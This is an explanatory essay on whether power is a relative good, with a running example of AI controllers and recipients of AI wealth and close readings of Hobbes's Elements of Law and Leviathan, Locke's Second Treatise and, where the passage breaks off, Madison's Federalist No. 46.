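# Power as a relative good: why rising wealth may not bring security or influence

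## What it means for a good to be relative

A relative good is one whose worth to its holder depends on how much other people have. Political theorists have long disputed whether power is such a good. In *The Elements of Law* (completed in 1640), Thomas Hobbes described power as "the excess of the power of one above that of another". If he was right, a general rise in wealth does not make everyone more powerful, because each person's rivals grow richer as well. Since 2024, writers on artificial intelligence have made a similar argument about the wealth that AI may produce. They argue that receiving a share of this wealth would not make people safer or give them more say over what happens to them if the resources of those who control the AI grew faster still.

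A bowl of rice feeds a person equally well whether the neighbours have one bowl or ten. Devon Cass's *Positional Goods and Social Equality* (2023) gives food and shelter as examples of resources that keep their value whatever others have. The value of strength in a fight, however, depends on how strong the opponent is. If two people start out equally strong, and one becomes 50% stronger while the other doubles his strength, the first will probably now lose. His extra strength still helps him carry a wardrobe upstairs, because the wardrobe's weight doesn't depend on how strong other people are. The same strength can therefore be absolute in one use and relative in another, and much of the argument about power depends on which use a writer has in mind.

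A good can also be unequally distributed without being relative. One man may own more coats than another, but the difference doesn't make his coats any warmer. In *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, the political scientist James Read (2012) argues similarly that one person having more power than another does not show, without some further assumption, that the first is powerful because the second is weak.

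### The basic terms

Capacity is whatever an actor can use to influence an outcome, such as money, arms, votes or computing. For parents who want a pedestrian crossing outside a school, it includes their spare evenings, savings and votes. Power-to is the ability to bring about an outcome. A swimmer who can cross a lake has the power to cross it, and we can say so without mentioning anyone else.

Power-over is the ability to affect what another person does or undergoes, including against that person's will. A landlord who can evict a tenant has it, and so does a parent who can send a child to bed. The parent example shows that power-over need not harm anyone. Read argues that even the political scientist Robert Dahl's well-known 1957 definition allows for such cases. Under that definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, which does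 not require that B end up worse off.

Having power over someone is different from prevailing against their resistance. Max Weber's definition, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), makes power the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Arash Abizadeh (2023) argues that many theorists have merged the two ideas, and that this is why so many of them think all social power is power over others. Someone who outbids a neighbour for a house has prevailed against the neighbour without gaining any ability to direct him. The distinction matters here because a weaker party can lose out to a stronger one that never gives it an order.

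Excess and share both measure an actor's capacity relative to its rivals'. Excess is the actor's capacity minus a rival's, and share is the actor's capacity divided by the total held by everyone in the contest. If one bidder at an auction has £300 and the only other bidder has £200, the richer bidder has an excess of £100 and a share of 60%.

A situation is zero-sum if one side's gain equals the others' loss, and variable-sum if all can gain or all can lose together. Dividing a cake is zero-sum. A blocked drain between two houses is a variable-sum problem, since both neighbours gain if they clear it and both lose if they spend their money suing each other instead. In 2009 Barack Obama told an audience in Russia that "the pursuit of power is no longer a zero-sum game". The political scientist Daniel Drezner replied, in an exchange covered by Mother Jones, that he would have agreed if Obama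 had been talking about prosperity, but that he still thought power was zero-sum.

### Three separate claims

Drezner's short reply leaves open which of three claims he was making, and arguments about power often run them together.

The definitional claim is that having power means having more of it than somebody else. If so, it makes no sense to say that everyone became more powerful last year, just as it makes no sense to say that every runner finished ahead of every other. The resistance claim is more modest, because it concerns the effects of power and not the meaning of the word. On this claim, when others resist, what a person's capacity achieves depends on how much capacity those others have. The growth claim is that economic growth cannot supply power in the way that it supplies shoes or heating.

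The resistance claim can be true even if the definitional claim is false, and Hobbes's later definition of power helps show why. In *Leviathan*, eleven years after *The Elements of Law*, he defined a person's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Read points out that this definition doesn't mention effects on other people, so it does not logically require one person's power to come at another's expense. It counts eloquence as power, along with riches that a person spends in free exchange. By this definition, a town that acquires clean water and a railway gives its residents more power without necessarily taking any from others.

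Suppose two neighbours, both richer since a railway reached their town, go to court over the boundary between their gardens. Each hires a lawyer, and what either gets for the money depends on what the other spends. Both have more power if power is defined as means, but doubling both budgets may leave their odds in court unchanged. Read's account of Hobbes is similar. He thinks Hobbes deliberately chose neutral, conflict-free language, then described how people with such means collide where good things are scarce and trust and enforceable law are weak or absent. *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation on whether everyone's power could rise at once, contains the most extreme version of this contrast between definition and practice, the possibility that a universal increase is "logically coherent yet practically impossible". The dissertation's own conclusion is more hopeful,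 treating such an increase as possible in principle and at least approachable in practice.

Proving that power is not comparative by definition does not answer the worry about unequal gains in wealth from AI, because that worry depends only on the resistance claim. Lawsuits and wars may be comparative, but that does not show that the town was as powerless after it got clean water as it was before.

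The growth claim follows directly from the definitional claim. If power is excess, one person's excess over another is the other's deficit, and the two cancel however much both of them own. The growth claim follows from the resistance claim only with qualifications. It covers only contested outcomes, so it doesn't apply to the swimmer and the lake. It also applies to people taken together and may not hold for a particular person. If growth reaches the weaker side faster than the stronger, it improves the weaker side's odds and worsens the stronger side's. But growth cannot improve everybody's odds against everybody else, because the sides' chances of winning a contest always add up to 100%.

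Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about positional goods, the general name for goods that growth cannot make available to everyone. In *Priority and Position*, Christopher Freiman (2014) quotes Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's view that "we cannot rely on growth" to lift the worse off where such goods are concerned, but he thinks less follows from it than they suppose. As Cass reports the argument, growth may enlarge the supply of what people use the good to get, so that a worker with less education than her competitors is still better off in an economy with more and better jobs. Something similar could hold for power if growth removed some of people's reasons for fighting. It is harder to see how it could hold for a struggle over who governs, because a richer country still has only one government to control.

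### A running example

Suppose one group, the controllers, decides how to use advanced AI, and another, the recipients, gets income or goods from it without deciding. In arbitrary units, with figures chosen only for illustration, recipients start with a capacity of 10 and controllers with 100. Some years later, recipients have 100 and controllers have 10,000. Recipients are ten times richer, but their share of the total has fallen from 9.1% to 1.0%, and the gap between the groups has grown from 90 to 9,900. If each side's chance of winning a dispute equalled its share, as in the simplest of the formulas that theorists call contest functions, the recipients' chance would have fallen from one in 11 to one in 101.

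It helps to set this beside two other ways in which recipients might have reached the same 100.

| | Recipients | Controllers | Recipients' share | Excess against recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 90 |
| Running example | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| Both sides grow tenfold | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 900 |
| Both sides gain 90 | 100 | 190 | 34.5% | 90 |

In each of the last three rows, recipients have ten times what they had, so the rows are identical for anything that works like food. For anything that works like a fight, the rows differ a great deal, and share and excess sometimes give different results. When both sides grow tenfold, the recipients' share stays the same, but the excess against them also grows tenfold. Which measure is the better guide depends on the contest. In a raffle, a person's chance of winning is her share of the tickets. Where opposed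 forces cancel one another unit for unit, as Hobbes supposed in 1640, the stronger side is left with its excess. In the running example, both measures move against the recipients, so the choice between them doesn't matter. The recipients would have needed 1,000 to keep their share, and 9,910 to keep the excess at 90.

The same reasoning is familiar from the study of states. Robert Gilpin, an international relations theorist whom Read quotes, wrote in 1975 that two states may both be gaining wealth, but that the effect of those gains on their relative positions is what matters politically.

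The numbers alone are not enough to judge the recipients' safety, however. Concluding that they have become less secure requires assuming that the two sides are rivals, that wealth turns into capacity, and that nothing else protects the weaker side. Writers have disputed each of these assumptions.

If controllers and recipients want the same things, the controllers' 10,000 is not a force against the recipients and may even work on their behalf. Read objects to theories that tie power to conflict alone and classify cooperation as something else, such as influence or exchange. He regards cooperation as just as permanent a part of social life as conflict. Abizadeh likewise counts the ability to achieve something with other people's assistance as a form of social power. The usual answer comes from the realist school in international relations, which holds that states must look to their relative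 strength because war is always possible. In its strongest form, this argument equates an actor's power today, even in peacetime, with its odds of winning a future violent conflict. Read thinks the argument should not be quickly dismissed or embraced, and he calls it an open question whether it applies with equal force inside a country. The argument does show that the example does not require open hostility, only a serious chance that the two sides will come to want incompatible things while the gap between them lasts.

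Wealth brings capacity less reliably than the phrase "ten times richer" suggests. In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, the political scientist David Baldwin (1979) criticised his colleagues for exaggerating how easily one power resource converts into another. A rich person cannot always turn a fortune into an army or a parliamentary majority, and laws can block the conversion. Cass considers a society in which extra wealth buys more consumer goods but neither greater political influence nor far better healthcare and schooling. He suggests that having less than others might not threaten anyone's standing there. He is writing about self-respect and social inclusion, so extending his point to physical security is an inference, though a natural one. He also cites Adam Smith's story of rich men who, once commerce offered them luxuries, spent on "trinkets and baubles" the wealth that had given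 them power over other people.

Converting wealth into power may also be harder for the recipients than for the controllers. The recipients' 100 may consist of monthly payments that they spend on rent and food, while the controllers' 10,000 may consist of computing capacity that they can use however they choose. In that case, the recipients could bring less to a dispute than their 100 suggests, and the gap in power is wider than the table shows.

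Most people, most of the time, have protections other than their own strength. A shopkeeper has far less capacity than a national supermarket chain or the police, yet on an ordinary day neither robs her. Courts, elections, allies and custom all help keep the stronger side from using its advantage. Read's own example is the democratic election, in which the losing party gives way without violence when the rules safeguard its future capacity for action, and with it the hope of winning later. Such a party can be both weak and reasonably secure, which Gilpin's arithmetic of relative gains does not capture. Read adds that these rules are not automatic. People had to create them, and the rival parties or the community as a whole may have to defend them when they are at risk. How well recipients could defend such rules with 1.0% of the capacity would depend partly on how many of the people who carry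 out the controllers' decisions took the recipients' side.

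## Hobbes on power as excess over others, 1640 to 1668

Hobbes defined power as excess in a single sentence in chapter 8 of *The Elements of Law*, a chapter about the pleasures of the mind. He thought these pleasures came mostly from looking ahead, and that someone who expects a good thing must also believe he has some power to get it, so he explained what he meant by power.

Hobbes first described power without comparing people, so a strong man alone on an island would have it. He equated power with the faculties of body and mind, meaning the body's capacities for nourishment, reproduction and movement, and the mind's capacity for knowledge. He then added what people acquire through these faculties, namely riches, positions of authority, friendship or favour, and good luck, which he attributed to the favour of God.

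Hobbes wrote that one man's power "resisteth and hindereth the effects of the power of another", and that power is therefore no more than the excess of one person's power over another's. His reason was that "equal powers opposed, destroy one another". He called such opposition contention.

Two people pushing on opposite sides of a door behave in roughly this way. If one pushes with a force of 60 and the other with 50, the door moves as if one person were pushing with a force of 10. If both push with 50, it stays where it is. If the unequal pair each gain 40, so that they push with 100 and 90, both are much stronger, but the door moves exactly as it did before.

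Hobbes's view of power as excess depends on his premise that one man's power resists another's, which he did not limit to people who want the same thing or to places without laws. If people's powers always resist each other, only the surplus ever has any effect, and it makes sense to call the surplus power. If they resist each other only sometimes, power is excess only sometimes. The reason he gave doesn't settle whether they always do, because it concerns powers that are already "opposed", and the chapter contains no argument that people's powers always are.

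Friendship is on Hobbes's list of powers, but it looks like a counterexample to his early claim that powers always resist each other, since the strengths of two friends add up. Sandra Field noticed this difficulty in *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (2014), and concludes that in the early theory friendship is not a power in the proper sense, but only a sign or channel of a person's natural faculties. She points to *De Cive* (1642), where Hobbes says that a man is worth "as much as he can do without relying on anyone else". Another response would be to keep friendship on the list and give up the claim about resistance, which is closer to what Hobbes did later.

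Field also doubts that Hobbes kept to the new meaning even in 1640. He went on to define honour as acknowledging that someone has an excess of power, which would be an excess of an excess if power already meant excess. He also described people with equal forces as having equal power, though by the excess definition neither would have any. She concludes that in this book the word still mostly means a person's faculties, and that comparison explains what those faculties achieve among other people. If she is right, the early Hobbes supports the resistance claim better than the definitional one, even though people quote a sentence of his for the latter.

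### Power as present means

The sentence about resistance does not appear in the matching chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), where Hobbes defined power as a person's present means to some future apparent good. An apparent good need only seem good to the person who wants it.

He divided these means into two kinds. Natural (or "original") powers are the "eminence of the Faculties of Body, or Mind", such as extraordinary strength, good looks, prudence or eloquence. People acquire instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, through their natural powers or through luck, and use them to acquire more power. For example, an eloquent lawyer wins a case and gains a reputation, which brings clients whose fees pay for assistants. Hobbes compared this growth to that of fame, and to heavy bodies that move faster the further they go.

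Hobbes's account of natural powers still involves some comparison. "Eminence" and "extraordinary" suggest standing out from other people, and if everybody became as strong as the strongest person is now, nobody's strength would be extraordinary. Field instead takes "eminence" to mean being conspicuous, so that others notice an ability and give it weight. This fits Hobbes's remark that the sciences are only a small power, because few people know enough to recognise them. On Field's reading, a chemist needs other people to recognise her ability, but she doesn't need to be better than other chemists.

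The largest change concerns what happens when powers meet. In 1640 Hobbes held that they cancelled each other, but in *Leviathan* the greatest human power is the combined power of many people, and having friends or servants is power because they are "strengths united". If ten people have a strength of 10 each and all resist one another, nobody has any excess. If they act together they have 100, and can overcome someone with a strength of 50 whom none of them could face alone. Such a combination may act by a single will, as a commonwealth does, or depend on its members' separate wills, as a faction does. In the English text Hobbes counted both as the greatest power. In the Latin edition of 1668, as Field notes, he ranked the single will first and the league of separate wills second.

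Hobbes wrote that riches joined with liberality are power because they bring friends and servants, but that riches without liberality expose their owner to envy, "as a Prey". A miser who doubles his fortune may therefore become less safe, even if nobody else's fortune changes, because he is a more tempting target for robbers and has no more people to defend him.

Hobbes's account of worth is also relevant, though less directly than it first seems. He defines a man's worth as his price, meaning what someone would give for the use of his power, which depends on other people's needs and judgment. An able commander is worth a great deal in wartime and less in peace, when an honest judge is worth more. The buyer sets the price, however highly the seller rates himself. Hobbes had written similarly in 1640 that a thing is worth as much as a man will give for the use of all it can do.

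Hobbes's example of the commander shows that a person's worth depends on other people's needs, but it leaves open whether worth is a relative good, which one person can gain only if someone else loses. When war breaks out, the commander's price rises without any other commander becoming weaker. His price would presumably fall if a dozen equally able commanders arrived in the same town, so it does depend partly on what others have, but Hobbes's example concerns only need.

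### Why people seek more than they need

In the best-known sentence on this subject in *Leviathan*, Hobbes attributes to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death (chapter 11, *Of the Difference of Manners*). By itself the sentence could describe greed, but his surrounding argument explains the desire differently.

1. Happiness is not a state of rest. A living person always has some further desire, and getting one thing is a step towards the next.
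2. People therefore want more than a single moment of enjoyment. They want "to assure forever the way of his future desire", as Hobbes put it of each of them.
3. Power is the means to future goods, so they want to be sure of keeping their power.
4. Nobody can be sure of keeping the power and means to live well that he now has "without the acquisition of more".
5. So people go on seeking more power, including those who would have been satisfied with what they had.

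Hobbes wrote that the cause of seeking more power is "not always" that a man hopes for greater delight or can't be content with a moderate power. Kings, his example, have the greatest power, and they work to secure it at home by laws and abroad by wars. They turn to fame, ease or flattery only after that. In the *Elements* he had mentioned Nero's music and the emperor Commodus's fighting as a gladiator as diversions of men who already had all the honour and riches they could get. Boredom could explain those cases, but it is not part of his argument about security.

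The fourth step is the doubtful one, because it could be true for reasons unrelated to other people. A farmer with enough grain for this year can't be sure of eating next year, so she wants a second barn. Her wish for more comes from insecurity, as Hobbes says, but it has a limit, and her neighbours can build barns too without making hers less useful. If the danger is the neighbours themselves, the limit disappears. Suppose she and one neighbour each have 10 fighting men, and each would feel safe with two more than the other. She hires two, he hires four, she hires another four, and neither will ever have enough.

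So the restless desire produces a need for relative power only if the threat comes from people who can respond in kind. Hobbes supplied this premise in the paragraphs that follow. He wrote that competition for riches, honour or command leads to enmity because one competitor gets what he wants by killing, subduing, supplanting or repelling the other. Fear of oppression, he added, makes people either strike first or seek help by joining with others, though the second response is easy to overlook.

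### Equality, distrust and striking first

Chapter 13 describes what such people would do to each other with no common power above them, which later writers call the state of nature. It begins by arguing that people are roughly equal. Hobbes allowed that some are stronger or quicker than others, but wrote that the weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He drily argued that wisdom is equal too, since nearly everyone seems content with his own share, which is usually a sign that a thing has been fairly divided.

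Hobbes argued that people with roughly equal abilities have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want a thing they can't both have become enemies. A man who sows a field and builds a house on a good site can expect others to come as a group and take the crop, and perhaps his life or liberty. The newcomers are then in the same danger from the next group. Since everybody can work this out, everybody distrusts everybody else, which Hobbes called "diffidence". The most reasonable protection is what he called "anticipation", which means mastering as many other people as possible, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger.

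This can happen even if few people enjoy conquest. Hobbes thought that "some" do, and that they pursue it further than their security requires. Others would gladly stay within modest bounds, but they could not survive for long by only defending themselves, so they have to increase their power too. In a valley of a hundred households, five that like conquering might be enough if nobody can tell which five they are.

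The other ninety-five act from fear alone, but they must have something to fear. If all hundred households were content and knew that the others were too, and there were enough land, none would have any reason to strike first. The argument therefore needs either goods that people can't share or a real chance of meeting somebody with a taste for superiority, but that taste doesn't have to be widespread.

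Hobbes used his readers' own habits as evidence. A man arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night, and locks his chests even inside his own house, although he knows that laws and officers exist to punish robbers. A locked door shows that its owner thinks some people might steal, which is about all the argument requires. It doesn't show that most people would. Hobbes admitted that this condition of war had never been general worldwide, but he gave civil wars, parts of America and the relations between kings as examples of it.

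Hobbes's claim in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* that people are roughly equal causes trouble for his 1640 definition of power. If power were simply the excess of one person's strength over another's, the strongest man would have power over all the rest and would be safe. But a weaker man may kill him in the night, and his strength helps him in an open fight only until the others combine. Hobbes's reason for wanting more power is thus also a reason to doubt that more power will bring safety, unless the gap is so wide that no plot or alliance could close it.

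In Hobbes's state of nature, nobody farms, builds or trades by sea, because no one can be sure of keeping what he makes. James Read, in his 1991 article on power in Hobbes's state of nature and civil society, describes people in this condition as acting as though one person's gain were always another's loss, with the result that everyone loses power. If power is the means to get what one wants, and everyone's means can shrink together, then the total is not fixed, and nothing in the definition prevents it from growing for everyone as well.

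### Glory

Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, distrust and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, and distrust makes them attack for safety. Glory makes them fight over trifles, such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion", that they take as signs of being undervalued. He thought everyone expects a companion to value him as highly as he values himself.

Hobbes made comparison part of glory, which he defined in the *Elements* as the passion that comes from thinking our own power is "above the power of him that contendeth with us". He likewise described laughter as a sudden glory at noticing some superiority in ourselves, though he allowed that the comparison could be with our own former self. A woman can laugh at the mistakes she made as a beginner without feeling superior to anyone else, and people could all enjoy that sort of glory at once, but the sort that worried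 Hobbes requires somebody else to be inferior.

Read uses the three motives to locate the source of the conflict. With glory, one person's gain is another's loss by definition. If glory were all people wanted, even a peaceful state would leave most of them miserable. Material gain is a mixed case, since one can get rich by robbing a neighbour or by trading with him. Safety is the opposite of glory, because two people who want only safety both gain from peace. They fail to get it mainly because neither can trust the other to disarm first.

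Read denies that glory is Hobbes's main explanation of conflict, and the text supports him. Hobbes wrote that people who try to destroy one another do it "principally" for their own preservation and only sometimes for pleasure. Read adds that Hobbes was giving advice as well as describing, since he wanted people to care more about staying alive and less about being admired. Anything that made people trust one another would remove the reason for seeking superiority out of fear, but it would not change a man who wants superiority for its own sake. A quiet life might even give him more time to think about it.

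### Whether Hobbes changed his mind

Scholars disagree about how much Hobbes's change of definition between the *Elements* and *Leviathan* matters. The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson thought it mattered very little because, as Field reports his view, power is comparative in the same way in both books. His fellow Canadian D. J. C. Carmichael, who published a long critique of Macpherson's interpretation of Hobbes in 1983, argued that Hobbes's account had changed. As Field describes Carmichael's view, everyone's power opposes everyone else's in the *Elements*, whereas in *Leviathan* the opposition is limited and leaves room for groups of friends. In his reply, *Leviathan Restored* (1983), Macpherson conceded that the critique looked devastating but called its essential arguments "without foundations" and expressly denied that Hobbes's account had changed.

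Read takes a position between them. He agrees that Hobbes's ideas changed in many respects, but thinks the 1640 sentence still accurately describes life in the state of nature as *Leviathan* presents it. On this view, Hobbes moved the conflict out of his definition of power and into people's circumstances. Read thinks Hobbes chose the neutral wording on purpose, and that it makes the picture of people in conflict more shocking.

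In his 1991 article Read asks whether power is zero-sum for Hobbes, and answers "no for natural power, yes for artificial power". Natural power is people's ability to get what they want, and nearly everyone has more of it once there is peace. Artificial power is the right to command, which people create by agreeing to obey a sovereign. They treat the ruler's will as the cause and their own action as the effect, and nobody can be both in the same relation. A subject may thus become richer and safer while giving up the right to govern himself, and Read questions whether such a person has become more powerful.

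Field argues for a much deeper change, in which Hobbes stopped thinking of power as something inside a person and came to see it as mainly other people's support. Her evidence comes from small differences between parallel passages. In 1640 riches deserve honour as signs of the faculties that earned them, while in *Leviathan* (1651) they are power if they win friends. Noble birth is first a sign of what one's ancestors could do, and later a sign that one can easily get help. Even a false reputation counts as power in *Leviathan*, as long as people act on it. Hobbes went furthest in *Behemoth*, his history of the English civil wars, where he wrote that the mighty owe their power entirely to "the opinion and belief of the people".

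Field illustrates the difference with two people racing for an apple. In the 1640 theory, the faster runner gets it and the slower one's speed is useless. In practice, the slower runner may have friends who will trip the other, or enough money to buy the apple afterwards. Field uses this example against Macpherson, arguing that depending on other people's support is not the same as having to outdo a rival in some faculty.

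The parallel passages are strong evidence that Hobbes had changed his view of what power consists of. They are weaker evidence that power had become any less relative, because people can compete for support too. If a thousand tenants each follow one of three lords, a lord can gain a follower only by taking one from another lord. Friendship is different, since both friends gain a helper. Much of the support that interests Field is more like the tenants' support for their lords. She says that it replaces the rough equality of individuals with inequality between larger and smaller groups.

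### Where powers do not oppose each other

One formula can cover both of Hobbes's definitions, although he didn't write one himself. Suppose that what a person can achieve equals her own means minus some fraction, *r*, of another person's means, where *r* is the part the other person turns against her. If *r* is 1, the other person uses everything they have to stop her, and only her excess counts, as in 1640. If *r* is 0, they leave each other alone and she can use all her means. If *r* is negative, the other person is helping her.

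If two people with 50 each oppose each other completely, both are left with nothing. If each turns half of his means against the other (*r* = 1/2), both are left with 25. If they leave each other alone, each keeps his 50, and if they cooperate completely, each has the use of 100. Doubling what both own still leaves them with nothing under complete opposition, but it raises each from 25 to 50 when *r* is one half. Equal growth therefore makes both more powerful in every case except complete opposition. The claim that such growth adds no power, taken as a claim about everything people want to do, requires Hobbes's premise that people's powers oppose each other completely.

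Unequal growth is harder on the weaker side. In the earlier example, the recipients become ten times richer but go from having a tenth of what the controllers have to a hundredth. The controllers can therefore cancel everything the recipients own with a smaller share of their own means. The recipients are better off than before only if the opposition has weakened enough to make up for this.

Rising wealth might affect security, since it can change how much people oppose each other. Hobbes listed the desire for a comfortable life, and the hope of earning one by work, among the passions that incline people to peace. In *Of the Difference of Manners* he added that people who love ease are willing to obey a common power, while the needy and hardy stir up trouble in the hope of improving their position. But he also thought that competition for riches leads to war, and he didn't say which effect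 would be larger.

Hobbes's remarks on kings suggest that rivalry between rulers can leave room for their subjects to prosper. He wrote that kings are always in the posture of gladiators, with their weapons pointed at each other and their spies at work. But this posture protects their subjects' industry, so the misery of the state of nature does not follow. Two rival kings may be no more powerful against each other than their grandfathers were, while their subjects have more of the means to get what they want.

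Hobbes's early definition of power as excess over others follows from his later definition of power as present means to get some good, if we add conditions. If two people want a thing that only one of them can have, each can use all his means to hinder the other, nobody else interferes, and their means cancel unit for unit, then the stronger one's present means to get it are exactly the excess of his means over his rival's. The derivation doesn't work in the other direction, because knowing who exceeds whom doesn't tell us what either person can do alone, such as swim across a lake.

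Chapter 13 of *Leviathan* comes close to making the first condition hold for everything. Where nobody can prevent theft or murder, somebody stronger might take a person's crops or house, so people contest even goods that are not scarce in themselves. The last condition holds less well, because strengths do not simply subtract if the weakest can kill the strongest. We can still reconstruct from the book the claim that, without protection from theft and murder, everyone's power depends on what others have and on whom they side with. This claim holds as long as people have only their own strength and their friends to rely on, which is the situation Hobbes wanted a sovereign to end.

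## Law in place of personal strength, 1651 to 1788

Hobbes proposed to end the state of nature by setting up a power so much stronger than any private person that neighbours would no longer need to be stronger than each other. People can promise one another to keep the peace, he wrote in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, but "covenants, without the sword, are but words". If nobody can punish those who break their promises, or the punishing power is too small, everyone will rely on his own strength, and Hobbes thought they would have every right to do so.

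Hobbes first considered less demanding forms of protection than submission to a sovereign. A few families could band together, but when numbers are small, a few extra men decide the fight, which encourages invaders. A large crowd is no safer if its members each follow their own judgment, because they get in each other's way and lose their combined strength. An alliance for a single war falls apart after the victory.

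Hobbes wrote that the number of people needed for security depends on "comparison with the enemy we fear". A group is large enough when the enemy's advantage is not so obvious that it tempts him to attack. Security in this sense is relative, but it doesn't require being the stronger side. It also fits badly with Hobbes's 1640 account, which measured power by subtracting one man's from another's. Ten men facing 20 and 990 men facing 1,000 are both ten men short, but only the first group is an easy target.

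Hobbes proposed that each person agree with every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same. This sovereign can then use everyone's strength, and fear of that strength keeps the peace.

Suppose two farmers with 10 and 12 hired men quarrel over a meadow. Without a court, the farmer with 12 will probably win, and the loser will hire more men next year. If a sovereign with 1,000 soldiers enforces a judge's ruling, the difference between 10 and 12 stops mattering, and it would still not matter if the richer farmer's band grew to 30. Both farmers can send their men back to the fields. In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that subjects may shine more or less among themselves, but in the sovereign's presence they shine no more than stars beside the sun.

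### Who enforces the sovereign's promises

The farmers' protection depends on a new and much larger inequality. The weaker farmer had two fewer men than his neighbour, and he now has 990 fewer than his ruler. Hobbes knew this and argued that no contract could bind the ruler.

In Hobbes's account, the subjects make their agreement with one another, and the sovereign is not a party to it. The sovereign could not have contracted with the people as a whole, because they were not a single body until they had a sovereign. Separate contracts with each person would be void once he ruled, because every subject has agreed to count the sovereign's acts as his own. And if one subject accused the sovereign of breaking his word while another denied it, no judge could settle the dispute, so they would be back to fighting.

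These arguments rest on Hobbes's earlier point that a covenant has no force except what it gets from "the public sword". Since the sovereign holds that sword, only the sovereign could enforce the sovereign's own promises. For the same reason, Hobbes thought that whoever commands the militia is sovereign, whatever title anyone else has, and that the powers of government are useless if separated. Judges can't carry out their rulings without soldiers, and the government can't pay soldiers without taxes.

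Chapter 21 of *Leviathan* describes how far the law limits the sovereign. Hobbes called civil laws "artificial chains", which people fasten from the sovereign's lips to their own ears. The chains are weak and hold only because breaking them is dangerous. A subject may sue the sovereign over a debt or a piece of land, before judges the sovereign has appointed, if the sovereign bases his claim on an existing law. If he takes the land by virtue of his power, the subject has no case. Hobbes applied this to the biblical King David, who had his innocent soldier Uriah killed. Hobbes wrote that David wronged God but did Uriah no injury, since Uriah had given him the right to do as he pleased.

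Hobbes expected readers to object that such subjects would be miserable. He replied that the worst any government does to its people in general is hardly noticeable beside a civil war, and that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, "in whose vigour consisteth their own strength and glory". The second reply is more useful because it gives rulers a motive to behave well. A king who ruins his farmers will have less to tax and fewer men to call up. But the motive lasts only while he needs them, and it protects them better as a group than as individuals, because a ruler loses little by killing one subject, as David lost only one soldier when he had Uriah killed.

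Subjects also keep some rights in Hobbes's theory, though these rights don't give them the means to resist. Nobody can give up the right to resist a person who is trying to kill him, and subjects' duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect them.

Sovereigns do have one practical weakness, since they can't do everything themselves. Rosemarie Wagner's dissertation on Hobbes's theory of law, *Laws Living and Armed* (2019), argues that Hobbes's sovereign rules mostly through law and so depends on how officers interpret and apply it. Wagner reports that other recent scholars take Hobbes to be defending a rule of law that constrains the sovereign. She disagrees, and thinks he let subjects act against the sovereign only to protect sovereignty itself. On her reading, a judge could perhaps ignore a decree that gave away command of the army, but it is much less clear that he could ignore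 one that was merely cruel.

### Polecats, lions and 100,000 men

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke used a premise very like Hobbes's to argue against absolute monarchy. People with no common judge to appeal to are still in the state of nature with each other. An absolute prince's subjects have no judge to appeal to against him, so they are still in the state of nature with him. They are worse off than before, because they have also lost the freedom to judge and defend their own rights.

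Locke granted in section 93 that subjects of an absolute monarch have laws and judges to settle their quarrels with one another. He doubted that this came from love of mankind, since an owner also stops his animals from hurting each other because they work for his profit. When subjects ask what protects them from the ruler himself, his flatterers tell them that merely asking deserves death. Locke wrote that people would accept this arrangement only if they were so foolish as to guard against "pole-cats, or foxes" but think it safety "to be devoured by lions".

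The comparison with livestock also suggests a limit to Hobbes's claim that a ruler's strength lies in the vigour of his subjects. A ruler who needs vigorous subjects may still harm some of them, just as a farmer who wants a healthy herd still sends some of it to the butcher.

Locke argued in section 137 that a person is in a much worse condition exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than to that of 100,000 single men. He reasoned that nobody can be sure the commander's will is better than other men's, although his force is so much greater. The total strength is the same in both cases, but in the first a single will directs it. Making everyone twice as strong would not help, since the commander would still have 100,000 times the strength of any one person.

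Suppose one man in ten would rob others if he could. Among 100,000 men acting alone, there are 10,000 would-be robbers, each about as strong as his victim. If one man commands them all, there is a 90% chance that he will rob nobody and a 10% chance that he will commit robbery that nobody can resist.

Someone on Hobbes's side could use the same figures to defend the king. With 10,000 robbers around, everyone will meet one sooner or later, and a 90% chance of a decent ruler looks attractive. Locke's argument requires that a single man can defend himself, but Locke is inconsistent about whether he can. In section 137 he claimed that people in the state of nature defend themselves on equal terms of force, even against "many in combination", which is hard to believe of one man attacked by twenty. In section 136 he had written that a man with only his own strength usually can't defend himself from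 injuries.

Locke's argument is stronger over several reigns. He observed that the first rulers may have been good men whom everybody trusted, but that time "had brought in successors of another stamp". If each new king has a 10% chance of being a robber, the chance of at least one robber in seven reigns is 52%. The argument is also stronger when it accounts for the size of the loss, because a lone robber can take what one household has, while the commander can take from everybody and leave no one strong enough to help.

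Locke wanted the joint strength of the 100,000 men to remain, but under standing laws made by assemblies whose members would afterwards have to live under them. He also wanted one set of people to make the laws and another to carry them out. He thought even absolute authority could have limits, and his example was the army, where a sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but can't order him to hand over a penny.

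The sergeant has officers above him, but in section 155 Locke considered a harder case, in which the executive holds "the force of the commonwealth" and uses it to stop the legislature from meeting. He answered that the people may remove the executive by force, but he didn't work out whether they would win. They might well lose, because in section 148 he had advised against dividing the public force between separate commands, which he thought would lead to disorder and ruin.

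### Madison's militia

James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote the essays in *The Federalist* to persuade Americans to adopt the Constitution drafted in 1787. Some opponents feared that the new federal government would raise an army and crush the states. In *The Federalist No. 46* (1788), Madison called this an extravagant supposition, then estimated the size of the forces on each side, which Locke had not done.

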